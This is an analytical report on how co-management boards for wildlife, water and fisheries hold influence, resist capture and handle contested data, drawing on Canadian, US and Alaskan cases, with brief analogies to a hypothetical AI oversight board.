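| Nunavut Water Board | Licences for large projects | Decides unless overridden with reasons | The minister can refuse the licence but can't rewrite it |
| Nunavut Water Board | Licences for smaller projects | Decides finally | The board's decision stands |
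| Gwaii Haanas Archipelago Management Board | Management of the protected area | Must consent jointly | The action waits while the two governments negotiate |
| Treaty tribes of Washington State | Salmon seasons and harvest plans | Must consent jointly | Either side can go to federal court, which enforces the tribes' share |

### How often ministers overrule boards

Ministers have the formal power to override co-management boards, but White found that they seldom rejected recommendations from the boards he studied in Canada's three northern territories. Few of these boards had more than one or two recommendations rejected. White examined about two dozen boards, which deal with wildlife, land use and development projects. He read their documents, attended some of their meetings and interviewed several dozen members, staff and officials between 2000 and 2007.

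White's main explanation is a rule he calls the "negative option". An ordinary advisory committee has to persuade a minister to act on its advice. With most of these boards, the minister usually has 60 or 90 days, and sometimes only 30, to reject a recommendation or, in some cases, change it. If the minister does nothing, the recommendation takes effect. A minister who objects must act quickly, usually put the objections in writing, and accept the political consequences, which two public servants quoted by White, one federal and one territorial, described as serious.

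He also found that Indigenous people held many of the seats. On each of the eight boards for which he gives figures, they made up between about 40 and 90 percent of everyone who had ever served. The Yukon Water Board existed before its land-claim treaty. Only one of its 12 members in the nine years before the treaty came from a First Nation, compared with 16 of 34 afterwards.

White concluded in 2008 that Indigenous peoples had significant influence through the boards, and far more than when officials in Ottawa made the decisions. He left open whether full self-government would give them more. His later book, *Indigenous Empowerment through Co-management* (2020), draws on case studies of several boards and finds that this influence is extensive, despite some constraints. Neither conclusion means that Indigenous people control the outcome.

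White's earlier study has limits, some of which he acknowledges. He described his evidence as fragmentary and impressionistic. He did not publish a count of decisions and rejections, so his study can't provide an acceptance rate. Many of the people he interviewed worked for the boards or sat on them. He also left out the boards in Quebec, so the Nunavik dispute isn't evidence for or against his findings about the territories.

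### Whether acceptance shows influence

Ministers may accept most decisions because boards avoid those they expect ministers to reject. Suppose most members of a board want a limit of 30 bears but expect the minister to refuse anything above 25. They choose 25, and the minister accepts it. A count of overrides would treat this as a success for the board, even though the minister's view determined the number. Political scientists call this the problem of anticipated reactions.

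Boards often have the information to make such predictions. The government's technical advisers can attend every meeting of the Nunavik board but cannot vote, and civil servants sit as members on some of the territorial boards. The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, whose work White discusses, thinks the adjustment goes deeper, because Indigenous participants have to adopt the state's assumptions and procedures before they can take part at all.

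A high acceptance rate can also mean that governments simply agreed with the boards. In an earlier article, *Strengthening indigenous peoples' influence* (2004), White conceded that governments would have accepted many recommendations on their merits, whatever the deadline. Some recent cases look like this, including Quebec's December 2026 ban on caribou hunting in part of the territory covered by the James Bay agreement. According to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Adoption of the Regulation respecting the upper limit of kill for caribou* (2026), the ban gave effect to a decision by the agreement's hunting, fishing and trapping committee. But the main herd had shrunk from more than 650,000 animals to about 136,000, and the government itself called the ban necessary. The case therefore can't show what would have happened if the government had disagreed with the committee.

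Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2025) accepted the Nunavik board's 2025 decision on bowhead whales within two weeks. This is similarly weak evidence, because the department had already changed some of the bowhead rules itself and may have had little to object to.

Ministers also sometimes prefer to let a board decide. White cites the researcher Peter Usher, who thought ministers saw a political advantage in leaving some hard choices to a caribou board. This gives the board real authority, but perhaps only on questions where the minister wants to avoid blame.

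The best evidence of influence comes from cases in which a minister had a strong reason to refuse. In the mid-1990s the Nunavut board recommended that Inuit hunters take one bowhead whale. The federal government had not approved such a hunt for nearly two decades and faced international pressure to refuse, but it let the hunt go ahead. In 2004 and 2007 a review board in the Northwest Territories advised against a small diamond exploration project and a uranium drilling project because of the harm to places of great cultural importance to Indigenous people. The minister stopped both projects despite heavy lobbying by the mining industry. These cases are hard to explain if boards only recommend what ministers already want. However, White chose them as examples of influence, so they don't show how often boards backed down without pressing their case.

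In the polar bear case, the board knew after the deputy minister's letter that the government considered 28 too high. It submitted 28 again, and the government overrode it, so the board clearly wasn't trying to avoid an override. A board that is never overridden may be very persuasive or very cautious, so a few overrides are compatible with real independence.

Better records could show whether a board influences ministers or anticipates what they will accept. Researchers would need the department's position before the board began its work, the board's early drafts and its final decision. If drafts regularly moved towards the department's position after officials had spoken, and no new evidence explained the change, the board was probably anticipating a rejection. The board had influence if ministers regularly accepted decisions far from their departments' original positions. Researchers would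 also need the board's confidential initial decisions, because a count of final decisions leaves out cases where a board gave way after the first rejection.

Another test would be whether a board's decisions shift when a more hostile minister takes office while the animals and the data stay the same. A shift would suggest that the board anticipates the minister's response. The Nunavut Water Board's two classes of licence might allow a third test. Researchers could compare projects just above and just below the size at which the minister gains the power to reject a licence. If the board set much stricter conditions on the smaller projects, the threat of rejection was probably holding it back on the larger ones.

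Without such records, White's work gives good support to the claim that the boards increased Indigenous influence, but weaker support to his stronger 2004 claim that wildlife boards in practice have the final say on most issues that come before them.

### The rules that matter when the parties disagree

A co-management board has more power if the higher authority can only refuse its decisions than if it can also rewrite them. A minister who wants a diamond mine to open can't remove the Nunavut Water Board's conditions from the licence, and must either accept them or reject the licence and delay the mine. The environment minister in the polar bear case didn't face that choice, because she could replace 28 with 23. If a government could override an AI oversight board, the board would be much stronger if the government could only return its release conditions for reconsideration, rather than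 delete them.

A board's power also depends on whether a contested action can go ahead during the dispute. At Gwaii Haanas the action has to wait, which favours the party that wants to prevent it. If a developer could release a model while the board's objection was under review, the objection could be upheld too late to prevent the release.

A minister's reasons for overriding a board are most useful when the board can still reply. In Nunavik the minister has to give reasons twice, but the board can respond only to the first set. The second set helps mainly in court or in the next negotiation. Because the minister must explain an override, the board does not have to prove the minister wrong to get an explanation. An AI board would need the same protection against a developer that cited safety tests or commercial risks only after the board had made its final decision.

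Deadlines can help either side, depending on what happens when they pass. Under White's negative option, a minister who misses the deadline loses the chance to object. If a developer could instead go ahead whenever a board failed to respond within 30 days, the deadline would work against the board, because the developer would gain from sending a complicated file at the last moment.

Finally, somebody must be able to enforce the rules. The Nunavik treaty lets anyone who is personally harmed or materially affected by a board decision challenge it in court. It has no matching clause for the minister's decisions, although all the parties agreed that courts could review them. The Cree and the board wanted broader declarations than Makivik, which had filed the case, but the judges would not grant them because neither had brought its own application. An affected group with no right to sue would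 depend on someone else to decide what to complain about and what remedy to seek.

Canada recently added a check outside the courts. A law that received royal assent on 19 November 2026 creates an independent commissioner to audit how the federal government carries out modern treaties and to report to Parliament, according to Nunatsiaq News' *Bill C-10 becomes law, creates modern treaty watchdog* (2026). Federal departments remain responsible for meeting the treaty obligations. The commissioner's audits could produce a full count of how often ministers reject or change the boards' decisions, which White's interviews could not.

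## Who captures co-management boards, and what prevents it?

A co-management board that can resist a minister may still serve a narrow group. The industry it regulates may fill its seats, a local elite may dominate its meetings, or the government agency that funds and staffs it may steer its decisions. Industry capture is easiest to study in the United States, where fishing interests have long held most of the appointed seats on the councils that manage ocean fisheries. Congress changed the councils' powers in 2006, and official figures cover the years before and after.

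### Fishing interests on the US councils

Congress set up eight regional fishery management councils in 1976. Together with NOAA Fisheries, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, they manage fishing in federal waters, up to 200 nautical miles offshore. Each council writes management plans for its region, sets yearly catch limits and divides the catch among groups of fishers. The Secretary of Commerce can reject a plan, so the councils have roughly as much power as the Canadian wildlife boards.

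According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026), each council's voting members include the head fisheries official of every state in the region and the regional director of NOAA Fisheries. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the others for terms of up to three years, mostly from lists that state governors submit. Each council decides by majority vote.

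In *Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils*, Eagle, Newkirk and Thompson (2003) studied the four councils with the most valuable fisheries. They surveyed members, followed one major decision at each council and obtained records of members' financial interests. Every year since 1985, about 80 to 90 percent of appointed members had represented fishing interests, and 60 percent had a direct financial stake in the fisheries they regulated. National conservation organisations had a representative on only one of the eight councils.

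As early as 1863, Congress had barred federal officials from decisions that could benefit them financially, but it exempted the councils from this rule. Members with a stake in a decision seldom had to step aside. About a third of survey respondents had at some point thought it unfair that a colleague with a financial interest took part in a decision, and more than half said the councils underrepresented environmental interests.

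The Pew Charitable Trusts, which supports marine conservation, initiated and paid for the study. The survey is also weak for the Gulf of Mexico, where members had heard that it was generally unwise to answer such surveys and only 24 percent replied. But the figures on seats and financial stakes do not depend on the survey.

Fishing groups have also complained about conflicts of interest. In *Conflicts of Interest Plague Fishery Councils*, Angers claimed that no Gulf Council member had ever stepped aside from certain votes on fishing quotas, not even one who could have sold his red snapper shares for more than $5 million. Angers was writing for a lobby for recreational fishers, who compete with commercial boats for the same fish, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

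### How catch limits rose above scientific advice

Before 2006, each council could set a catch limit above the one its scientific committee recommended. The same members decided how many fish people could catch and who could catch them. Suppose scientists advise a limit of 10 million pounds, while commercial and recreational fishers each want six million. The council can disappoint one or both groups, or it can satisfy both by raising the limit to 12 million, which leaves fewer fish in later years.

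Scientific uncertainty made this easier. Scientists gave a high and a low estimate of the acceptable catch for a mackerel fishery in the Gulf of Mexico. Eagle and colleagues compared these estimates with the council's quotas from 1985 to 1999 and cited the fishery as an example of a council exceeding scientific advice. NOAA Fisheries could have intervened, but it seldom rejected a council's decision.

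The North Pacific Council, which manages the waters off Alaska, rarely if ever exceeded the catch limits its scientists recommended. In 2002, none of its major stocks with a known status was subject to overfishing, while in five of the other regions more than 35 percent were. Yet the council had no member from an environmental organisation. Under some conditions, a board with many industry members can apparently still respect a safety limit.

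Those conditions may be hard to copy. Until the late 1980s, foreign fleets did most of the fishing off Alaska, and American fishers wanted strict limits that would leave fish for them. The council also capped the total catch of bottom-dwelling fish in the Bering Sea at 2 million tonnes, even if scientists thought more would be safe, and made the industry pay for independent observers on larger boats. Critics add that valuable crab stocks declined under the council, and that nobody knew whether many of its major stocks were overfished.

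### The 2006 reform

In 2006 Congress made the scientific recommendation a ceiling. Managers now set and enforce a catch limit in five steps:

1. Scientists assess the size of the stock and how heavily people are fishing it, and other scientists review the assessment.
2. The council's scientific committee recommends the largest acceptable catch.
3. The council sets an annual limit, which may be lower than the recommendation but not higher.
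4. The council divides the catch among commercial, recreational and charter fishing, and sometimes among states.
5. NOAA Fisheries monitors the catch and can close the fishery when it reaches the limit. If the catch goes over, the managers have to correct the problem, for example by lowering the next year's limit.

Council members can still argue about shares, but they can no longer settle the argument by raising the total catch above the ceiling. Eagle and colleagues had proposed a stricter separation, in which a national regulator would take over conservation and the councils would only divide the catch. Congress left both jobs with the councils but limited their discretion over conservation.

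A weakness of the reform is that each council appoints its own scientific committee. Members may be government employees, academics or independent experts, and they must disclose their financial interests. But a council that wanted a higher ceiling could still try to choose scientists who were likely to recommend one.

### What happened to the fish

A stock is subject to overfishing when people catch it faster than the rate that gives the largest sustainable yield. It is overfished when its population is too small to support that yield. Overfishing status reflects catch limits more closely, because a population can take decades to recover after fishing pressure falls. The table compares the 2002 figures that Eagle and colleagues used with those in NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*, counting only stocks whose status is known.

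| Measure | 2002 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to overfishing | 66 of 274 stocks (24%) | 23 of 372 stocks (6%) |
| Overfished | 86 of 237 stocks (36%) | 42 of 263 stocks (16%) |

Between 2000 and the end of 2024, 51 fish stocks recovered to their target size. In its latest annual report, for fiscal year 2025, NOAA removed eight stocks from its overfishing list and added none, which brought the total down from 23 to a record low of 15 (Cooke, 2026, *Number of stocks on NOAA’s overfishing list drops to an all-time low*). *Charting the Course on Recreational Fishing Data* (Grimm, 2026) puts the share of stocks not subject to overfishing at 96 percent, also a record.

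It is uncertain how much of this improvement came from the ceiling. The 2006 law also introduced annual limits and required managers to respond when catches exceeded them. A decade earlier, Congress had told the councils to rebuild overfished stocks, usually within ten years, so some of the gains would probably have come anyway. No comparable American fisheries stayed under the old rules to show what would have happened without the law.

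The two sets of figures also cover different lists of stocks, because the agency managed 932 stocks in 2002 and 522 stocks or groups of stocks in 2024. NOAA Fisheries acknowledges that a stock's status can also change because scientists revise their methods or because the ocean changes.

Some recent successes also owe little to the councils. Pacific bluefin tuna, the only stock that reached its target in 2024, recovered after international commissions agreed to reduce the catch. Atlantic blue marlin was one of the eight stocks that left the overfishing list in 2025, but the Secretary of Commerce, rather than a council, manages it and the Atlantic's other far-ranging species.

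Still, the ceiling very likely helped. It removed one way councils had allowed too much fishing, and overfishing fell sharply afterwards. In 2024 about 91 percent of stocks stayed within their annual limits, so most of the limits restrained what people caught. The North Pacific council's earlier record also supports this, since it had treated scientific advice as a ceiling before the law required it. This is reasonably good evidence that a binding limit can protect a resource even when the regulated industry holds many of the votes.

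### Pressure on the ceiling since 2025

The ceiling was still law in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Trump administration wants Americans to catch more fish. In April 2025 the president signed an executive order that listed "restrictive catch limits" among the burdens on the fishing industry and required every council to recommend changes.

In July 2026 the head of NOAA Fisheries published a list of priorities for each region. In *Reducing Burdens on Domestic Fishing and Increasing Production*, Piñeiro Soler (2026) also urged the councils to consider dropping species from their management plans if they no longer needed conservation and management. The annual limits are part of the plans, so dropping a species would remove its limit.

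Later in the year the agency announced that it would revise its national standards to raise yields and would use more industry data in stock assessments, according to SeafoodSource's *NOAA Fisheries announces priorities for restoring American seafood competitiveness*. The ten national standards are in the statute, so the agency can change only its guidelines for applying them. The environmental group Ocean Conservancy warned that even this could weaken overfishing prevention and the science managers use. Experts quoted in Inside Climate News' *NOAA Fisheries Takes A ‘Sharp Turn Away From Science’* expected the new priorities to erode fish stocks. The record-low overfishing figure can't show whether they are right, because fiscal year 2025 ended before most of these changes.

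A more direct challenge came over red snapper in the South Atlantic, a stock still recovering from overfishing. Recreational fishers could take 22,797 fish a year, according to National Fisherman's *Red snapper fight heads to court over expanded South Atlantic seasons*. EDF (2026), an environmental group that took part in the case, says fishers exceeded the 2025 limit in two days. On 1 May 2026 NOAA Fisheries gave four states exempted fishing permits, which allow fishing outside the normal rules for purposes such as research. The permits allowed a 39-day season in Florida and 62-day seasons in Georgia and the Carolinas.

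Commercial fishers sued, arguing that the catch would far exceed the limit. The States of Florida, Georgia and South Carolina (2026) replied that a ruling against the permits would undermine their research on red snapper, and that the commercial fishers wanted to protect their own profits. On 21 May, the day before Florida's season was due to open, a federal court halted fishing under the permits while the case continued. The states then asked the agency to withdraw the permits, and it did on 29 June, according to NOAA Fisheries (2026).

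Three of the states applied again in July. The agency received more than 6,000 comments, most in favour, but some commenters raised legal objections and doubted that the projects would prevent overfishing. According to NOAA Fisheries' *South Atlantic Red Snapper State Data Collection and Management Exempted Fishing Permits* (2026), the agency issued new permits with different harvest levels and seasons from those the states had proposed, to reduce the risk of overfishing.

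So the policy changes have left the ceiling in place but put pressure on it through exemptions, guidelines and the choice of which species it covers. In the snapper case, the ceiling held because a court acted within three weeks and commercial fishers had both the right and a financial reason to sue. A safety limit on AI releases would have a similar weakness if officials could exempt a wide release by calling it a research trial. Someone outside the agency would need to be able to challenge the exemption before the release.

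### When the agency steers the board

The agency that issued the snapper permits works with the councils and has several kinds of influence over them. Its parent department appoints many of the councils' members, its scientists prepare most of the stock assessments, and it passes federal funding on to them. In July, six weeks after the court halted the first set of permits, the agency listed support for the states' snapper permits among its priorities for the South Atlantic.

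A government may legitimately set priorities for a public resource, so the list isn't evidence of capture by itself, and many of its items matched what the councils had proposed. The danger is that members who want another term, or who need the agency's money and data, will stop objecting to things they oppose.

The African committees that Hara and Nielsen reviewed are a clearer case, because they mostly helped fisheries departments carry out decisions officials had already made. One sign that an agency has not captured a board is that the board sometimes refuses to do what the agency wants, as the Nunavik board did over polar bears. A company that pays for its own overseers could gain the same kind of hold over them, and the industry-funded citizens' councils in Alaska face this risk.

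### Local elites

Moving decisions closer to the people who use a resource can protect them from a distant ministry but leave them exposed to powerful neighbours. Chiefs, large boat owners and local politicians usually have more time for meetings, better connections and more practice at dealing with officials. If a new committee controls licences or project money, they also have the most to gain from joining it.

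*Power Struggle, Dispute and Alliance over Local Resources* (Béné et al., 2009) examined reforms meant to give local people more control over inland fisheries in several African countries. It found that the reforms had mostly rearranged power among officials, traditional chiefs and other local leaders, and had done little for ordinary fishers. Elections and committees did not help much if nobody could hold the new decision-makers to account.

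Elite capture isn't inevitable. Cinner and colleagues, for example, found no evidence of harm to poorer people on co-managed reefs. *Elite capture risk and mitigation in decentralized forest governance regimes* (Persha and Andersson, 2014) links the involvement of outside organisations, such as non-governmental groups, to a lower risk of elite capture in community forests. These organisations may be able to train less powerful members, monitor how leaders spend money and give people somewhere to complain.

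This evidence is useful, but it does not prove that the outsiders prevented capture. They may prefer to work in communities where leaders are already fairly open, and leaders with something to hide may keep them away. An outside organisation also has its own funders and aims, so it can become another group that speaks for local people without answering to them.

### Women's exclusion

Women make up nearly half of the world's fisheries workforce but seldom have much say in fisheries management. Of 124 published case studies of small-scale fisheries, 75 recorded how much women participated in management. Women had no role in 22 of those cases, a limited role in 39, and an active role in only 14.

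Some of this exclusion is formal. In coastal South Africa, officials met with community fishing organisations but did not invite the women who harvest mussels. In other places women may attend but find it hard to, because meetings take place in the evening when they are looking after children. In south-west Madagascar, women came to meetings but few spoke, and some said people did not respect their opinions when older men were present.

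Definitions can exclude people before a board first meets. El Salvador has defined fishers as people who catch fish in the open sea with boats and nets. Women there rarely use boats to fish, so national statistics have left out their work. An AI board would make a similar mistake if it reserved its public seats for a developer's customers.

Excluding people from decisions can do practical harm. In the Solomon Islands, a community closed an area where mainly women fished to all fishing, without including women in the discussion. Across the case studies, women's active participation was associated with good effects and their exclusion with bad ones. The association was statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests, because researchers chose which effects to report and few measured the state of the fish. Communities that include women may also be better run in other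 ways, which could explain some of the good effects.

Research on fisheries committees in Melanesia suggests that equal numbers of women and men are necessary but don't ensure that women have a meaningful role. When meetings are held, what language people use and who speaks first can matter as much as the number of seats women hold.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Separating the safety limit from the division of benefits has the best support, mainly because of the American figures. For AI, one body could decide which test results rule out a release, while another decided who gets access to the models that pass and on what terms. A single board that did both would be tempted, as the councils were before 2006, to loosen the safety limit so that every party had more to share. The people who set the limit would also have to be independent of those who gain from loosening it, which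 the American arrangement only partly achieves.

Letting affected groups choose their own members changes who sits on a board. First Nations people, for example, held a much larger share of the seats on the Yukon Water Board after the territory's land-claim treaty. For most seats on the US councils, a governor decides which fishers or conservationists to nominate, but tribal governments supply the list of candidates for one seat on the Pacific Council.

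It is less certain that broader membership improves decisions. Several North Pacific members told Eagle and colleagues that a diversity of views had helped them, but the statistical link d'Armengol and colleagues found is very imprecise. Whoever decides which groups choose a member can also shape the board before it meets.

Disclosing council members' financial interests did not do much by itself. Eagle and colleagues could obtain the records from the agency, so the conflicts were on record while the overfishing continued. The public can learn from disclosure which members to distrust, but those members can still vote.

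Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, goes further, but the councils used it too rarely to show whether it works. Strict recusal would also be hard where 60 percent of the appointed members have a stake in the fishery, because too few people might be left to vote. It suits boards where only a small minority of members have conflicts, which depends on how members get their seats.

Recall and fixed terms have the least evidence behind them. The Secretary of Commerce can remove an appointed council member if two-thirds of the council's voting members recommend it, but the people the member is supposed to represent can't. A fixed term gives some protection against sudden dismissal, but if it is short and renewable, the member still has to please whoever decides on reappointment. Angers criticised the Gulf Council member with the snapper shares just before the Secretary was due to decide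 whether to reappoint him.

The right terms of office probably depend on who appoints the member. If a government or an AI developer appoints a member, a long term without renewal would make that member harder to pressure. If an affected group appoints its own member, a shorter term or a power of recall would help the group replace someone who had stopped representing it.

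## How do boards cope when others hold the data?

A vote gives little influence to a board member who can't check the facts behind a proposal. If a wildlife agency reports that a herd can withstand the loss of 100 animals a year, a hunter on the board can vote against that number but can't easily defend a different one. Most other members will follow the agency, so the hunter's vote won't change the decision.

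Board members can be at a disadvantage for three reasons. Officials may withhold information, as they did when they kept their doubts about the Inuit study from the Nunavik board. Members may have the information but lack the training or staff to interpret it. Or officials may discount important things members know because they are told as memories and stories instead of statistics. Each problem needs its own remedy, since disclosure is little use to someone who can't interpret a population model, and a technical adviser can't do much if officials won't act on what hunters have seen.

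### Counting sheep in Yukon

*Reevaluating the Co-Management Success Story* (Nadasdy, 2003) describes a committee that tried for almost three years to combine hunters' and biologists' knowledge and succeeded only once. In November 1995 the Kluane First Nation, in south-west Yukon, called a meeting about the decline of Dall sheep, white mountain sheep whose rams are valuable trophies. The meeting led to the Ruby Range Sheep Steering Committee, whose members came from First Nations, the territorial and federal governments, environmental groups and businesses that guide trophy hunters. The committee could only make recommendations to the territory's wildlife board.

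Biologists and outfitters thought the decline in sheep was small and temporary. They blamed several years of bad weather, possibly made worse by predators, low-flying aircraft and all-terrain vehicles, and did not think hunting had contributed. Kluane members said the population had been falling since the 1960s and was now in crisis, mainly because of hunting by outfitters. They wanted a ban on sheep hunting, or at least a quota.

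Each side knew things the other did not. Biologists first surveyed the range from the air in 1974, and had done so fairly regularly only since 1979. They flew at most once a year, usually in June. Some elders remembered the range in the 1920s, and hunters saw the sheep in every season. But the hunters did not count the sheep systematically, and their accounts differed because no two hunted in exactly the same places. One biologist told Nadasdy that such knowledge was "too fluid and dependent upon individuals" to combine with science.

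The committee had to agree on how many sheep it wanted in the range. Every hunter who spoke to it said there had once been many more, and that the decline began before the first survey. But the committee chose 1,314, the 1980 count, because it was the highest from any aerial survey and the biologists would not accept a higher target. The committee also limited its work to the area the biologists had surveyed. This excluded the White River country to the north, where one hunter remembered seeing 600 sheep from a single mountain in the 1950s, but hunters now had trouble finding any.

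The one success came after the July 1996 survey, which found 147 fewer sheep than the year before, a drop of almost 26 percent. The biologists had flown a month later than usual, and snow on the mountains made white sheep hard to see. That autumn, eight guides working for an outfitter on the committee made their own count. It closely matched the survey except in one zone, where the guides found about 100 sheep in a place the biologists had seen without any. The biologists and the outfitter met and concluded that these sheep had been outside the survey area in July and had since returned. By the time they reported to the committee in January 1997, they were confident that the population had not fallen.

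Nobody had invited the Kluane members to that discussion. They saw that the biologists had accepted a count from a man who earned his living from sheep hunting, after refusing to act on the word of respected elders. Nadasdy thinks this may have damaged the Kluane members' confidence in the committee more than any other event.

The committee made 24 recommendations. Half dealt with uncontroversial matters such as education and predators, and six with future research. On hunting, it asked for a voluntary limit on the total kill of 2 percent of the population. But it asked other Yukon residents to stop hunting sheep and expected First Nations hunters not to resume, so the outfitters received the entire 2 percent. One outfitter killed 17 sheep in 1997 after promising to stop at 12. By spring 1998 the government had acted on only one recommendation, a restriction on all-terrain vehicles that it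 had already been considering.

Most of the biologists still thought the process had succeeded because hostile groups had talked civilly and reached a consensus, but most Kluane members thought it had failed because nothing had changed for the sheep.

### Were the obstacles political?

Nadasdy argues that differences in method can't explain the failure. The outfitter and the biologists had counted in different months, one from the ground and the other from the air, and had to guess where the sheep had gone in between, but they still combined their results. The biologists may have believed the elders, but they couldn't recommend a hunting ban without evidence that other scientists would accept. Yukon had only 20 outfitters, but they were well organised, and at least two members of the territorial legislature in 1995, including the government leader, were former outfitters. A biologist who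 supported a ban on the elders' word alone would have risked their reputation for a measure the government was unlikely to adopt.

The comparison between the outfitter and the elders is weaker than Nadasdy suggests. The outfitter's count covered the same year and used the same zones as the government survey, and it supported a suspicion the biologists already had about their own results. But no new count could check how many sheep lived in the range in 1960. Nadasdy also doesn't show that the elders' account of the decline was correct, though his argument about how the committee treated it doesn't depend on that.

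He is more persuasive about the consequences of believing each side. Accepting the outfitter's count meant doing nothing, while accepting the elders' account would have meant restricting an influential industry. The White River decision also supports him. A survey there could have tested what hunters said about present numbers, but the committee treated the lack of survey data as a reason to leave the area out. Surveys were expensive, which may partly explain this choice. In *Hunters and Bureaucrats*, a review of Nadasdy's book on the same case, Bierwert (2004) notes that both sides spoke dismissively of each other's knowledge, but the biologists controlled the process.

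Nadasdy suggests giving First Nations full power over wildlife decisions. They would no longer have to convince the government's biologists, but they would still need to find out how many sheep there were.

### Boards with their own staff

White (2006), in *Cultures in Collision*, accepts that traditional knowledge had little influence on the Ruby Range committee, but argues that boards created by land-claim treaties are different. They have constitutional protection and far more staff and money, and ministers who want to overrule them must act quickly. White studied the Nunavut wildlife board and a board that reviews development projects in the Mackenzie Valley, in the Northwest Territories, and found that both had made "substantial and sincere efforts" to use traditional knowledge. The Nunavut board did so more easily because it deals with animals that hunters know well, while the Mackenzie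 Valley board handles complicated legal questions.

One of the Mackenzie Valley board's hearings shows how hard this can be even for a board with resources. In February 2004 the board considered an oil company's plan to expand drilling in the Cameron Hills. Presenters could speak for as long as they needed, and one First Nation showed a 50-minute video about how its people used the land. But some elders had to speak in English because the board had no interpreter for Chipewyan, their preferred language. The company argued that because First Nations couldn't list people who had hunted or trapped in the area in the past few years, they did not use it. The elders replied that hunters follow the animals and might well return. The final record held 234 documents, nearly all in English. The board recommended that the project go ahead with conditions.

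White concludes that bureaucratic procedures limit how far either board can use traditional knowledge. His evidence that the boards tried to use it is stronger than his evidence that hunters' knowledge changed their decisions. He and Nadasdy disagree less than they first seem to. Nadasdy, according to Bierwert, accepts that co-management can work elsewhere, and he and White both think a board's legal and political position affects whose knowledge it can use.

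### Whales under the ice

A dispute over bowhead whales in Alaska ended better for the hunters. In June 1977 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, banned Alaska Native hunters from taking bowheads. *Introduction*, a 1980 overview of the dispute by Tillman, the director of the federal marine mammal laboratory, gives the figures behind the ban. Observers on the ice at Point Barrow had counted 352 whales in spring 1976 and 327 in 1977. Adjusting for the hours when nobody could watch raised the counts to 762 and 715.

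The IWC's scientists knew that observers missed some whales, including those that swam past underwater or took channels farther offshore, and might count others twice. They therefore estimated that there were 600 to 2,000 whales, most likely about 1,300. This was only 7 to 11 percent of the population before commercial whaling. Hunters had struck 111 whales in 1977 but landed only 29, and nobody knew how many of the others had died.

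Whaling captains thought the census was missing many more whales than the scientists allowed for. According to *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice*, an account by the North Slope Borough, the regional government of Arctic Alaska, scientists believed the migration stopped when the open channels in the ice closed. The captains said whales kept travelling under the ice, where observers couldn't see them. One captain, Harry Brower Sr., said, "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting."

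Researchers could test this claim. *Ice-Based Census of Bowhead Whales Migrating Past Point Barrow, Alaska, 1978-1983* (1989) describes how they set up a second observation post to record whales that the main post had missed, and used the results to correct the count for each level of visibility. This helped with whales near the ice edge, but observers could see only about four kilometres. To locate whales farther away, researchers placed several microphones underwater. A whale's call reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, and North Slope Borough's *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census* explains that researchers use the delays to calculate the whale's position. They tracked whales under the ice as far as 20 kilometres from its edge.

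Aerial photographs provided a separate check. Researchers identified individual whales in photographs from 1985 and 1986 and estimated the population from how often the same animals reappeared. Their estimates ranged from about 4,700 to 7,000 whales, depending on the calculation method. These estimates had wide margins of error but were comparable with those made from the ice and with microphones.

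The IWC agreed to correct for whales beyond the observers' view and for periods when the channels were closed. According to the borough, the estimates roughly doubled as a result, and the hunters' quota rose. In the table, the figures for 1980 and 1988 come from Allen and Angliss, who list later recalculations of the early counts. The figures for 2001 to 2011 come from North Slope Borough's *Ice-Based Census*, and the most recent from NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead Whale*.

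| Year | Estimated whales | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,300 | Ice counts, with a rough allowance for missed whales |
| 1980 | 3,885 | Corrected ice counts |
| 1988 | 6,928 | Corrected ice counts |
| 2001 | 10,470 | Corrected ice counts |
| 2004 | 12,634 | Aerial surveys and photographs |
| 2011 | 16,892 | Ice counts, microphones and aerial surveys |
| 2019 | 15,229 | Average of an ice-based and an aerial survey |

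Population growth of about 3.4 percent a year explains only part of the increase. At that rate, 1,300 whales in 1977 would have become about 1,400 by 1980, but the recalculated estimates for 1980 to 1983, though imprecise for any single year, are all between 3,885 and 7,395. The first estimate was therefore much too low, as the captains had said.

### The hunters take over the count

The US government first chose a legal route to the ban that required no formal hearing, which risked excluding the hunters from the decision. But before the IWC met again in December 1977, the government worked with the hunters on a plan for a limited hunt and more research. The IWC's scientists still opposed any hunting, but its member governments considered the hunters' needs and allowed 12 landed whales or 18 strikes in 1978, whichever came first.

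The hunters had meanwhile formed the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission. Since 1981 it has managed the hunt with the US government under a cooperative agreement. The IWC still sets the overall limit, and the hunters' commission divides it among the whaling villages.

The federal government also transferred control of the census to the hunters' commission in 1981, and the borough took it over the following year. Iñupiat, the Indigenous people of the region, run the borough's wildlife department, which employs both scientists and hunters, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The department has worked on the census with researchers from several universities, and its funders have included the federal government and the oil company BP.

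This arrangement creates a conflict of interest. The borough runs the count and says that maintaining the whale quota is one of its main goals, so it has a reason to want a high count. But it has to present its results to the IWC, and aerial surveys can check them by a different method. Checking the borough's count in these ways may be more practical than finding a neutral organisation to do the count, since federal scientists had not produced an accurate number either.

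Counting bowhead whales is also expensive and unreliable. The IWC requires a new estimate at least every ten years, but bad weather and dangerous ice often interrupt the count. In Alaska Public Media's *To get count on bowhead whales, North Slope scientists head out* (2019), a borough scientist said that only one in three counts on the ice succeeds.

The whalers had several advantages over the Kluane hunters. Their main claim was about whales that were still swimming past, so researchers could check it with instruments. They gained control of a funded research programme. The US government also had a reason to help, because it wanted to protect whales without abandoning Native hunters. Still, the IWC changed its estimate only after the captains' knowledge had been expressed in numbers. The case shows how much hunters can gain when scientists work for them, but it doesn't refute Nadasdy's argument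 about whose evidence officials will act on.

### Trials of community monitoring

Both disputes are single cases, and many things besides the handling of data affected how they ended. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger causal evidence. It reports coordinated randomised trials in six countries, which introduced monitoring to 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others.

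Organisers trained local people to observe a forest or water source and paid them to report on it for at least a year. The monitors shared their findings with other residents through leaflets or meetings, and in most countries also with the people or organisations that managed the resource. *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, Purohit's summary of the trials, describes the main differences between sites.

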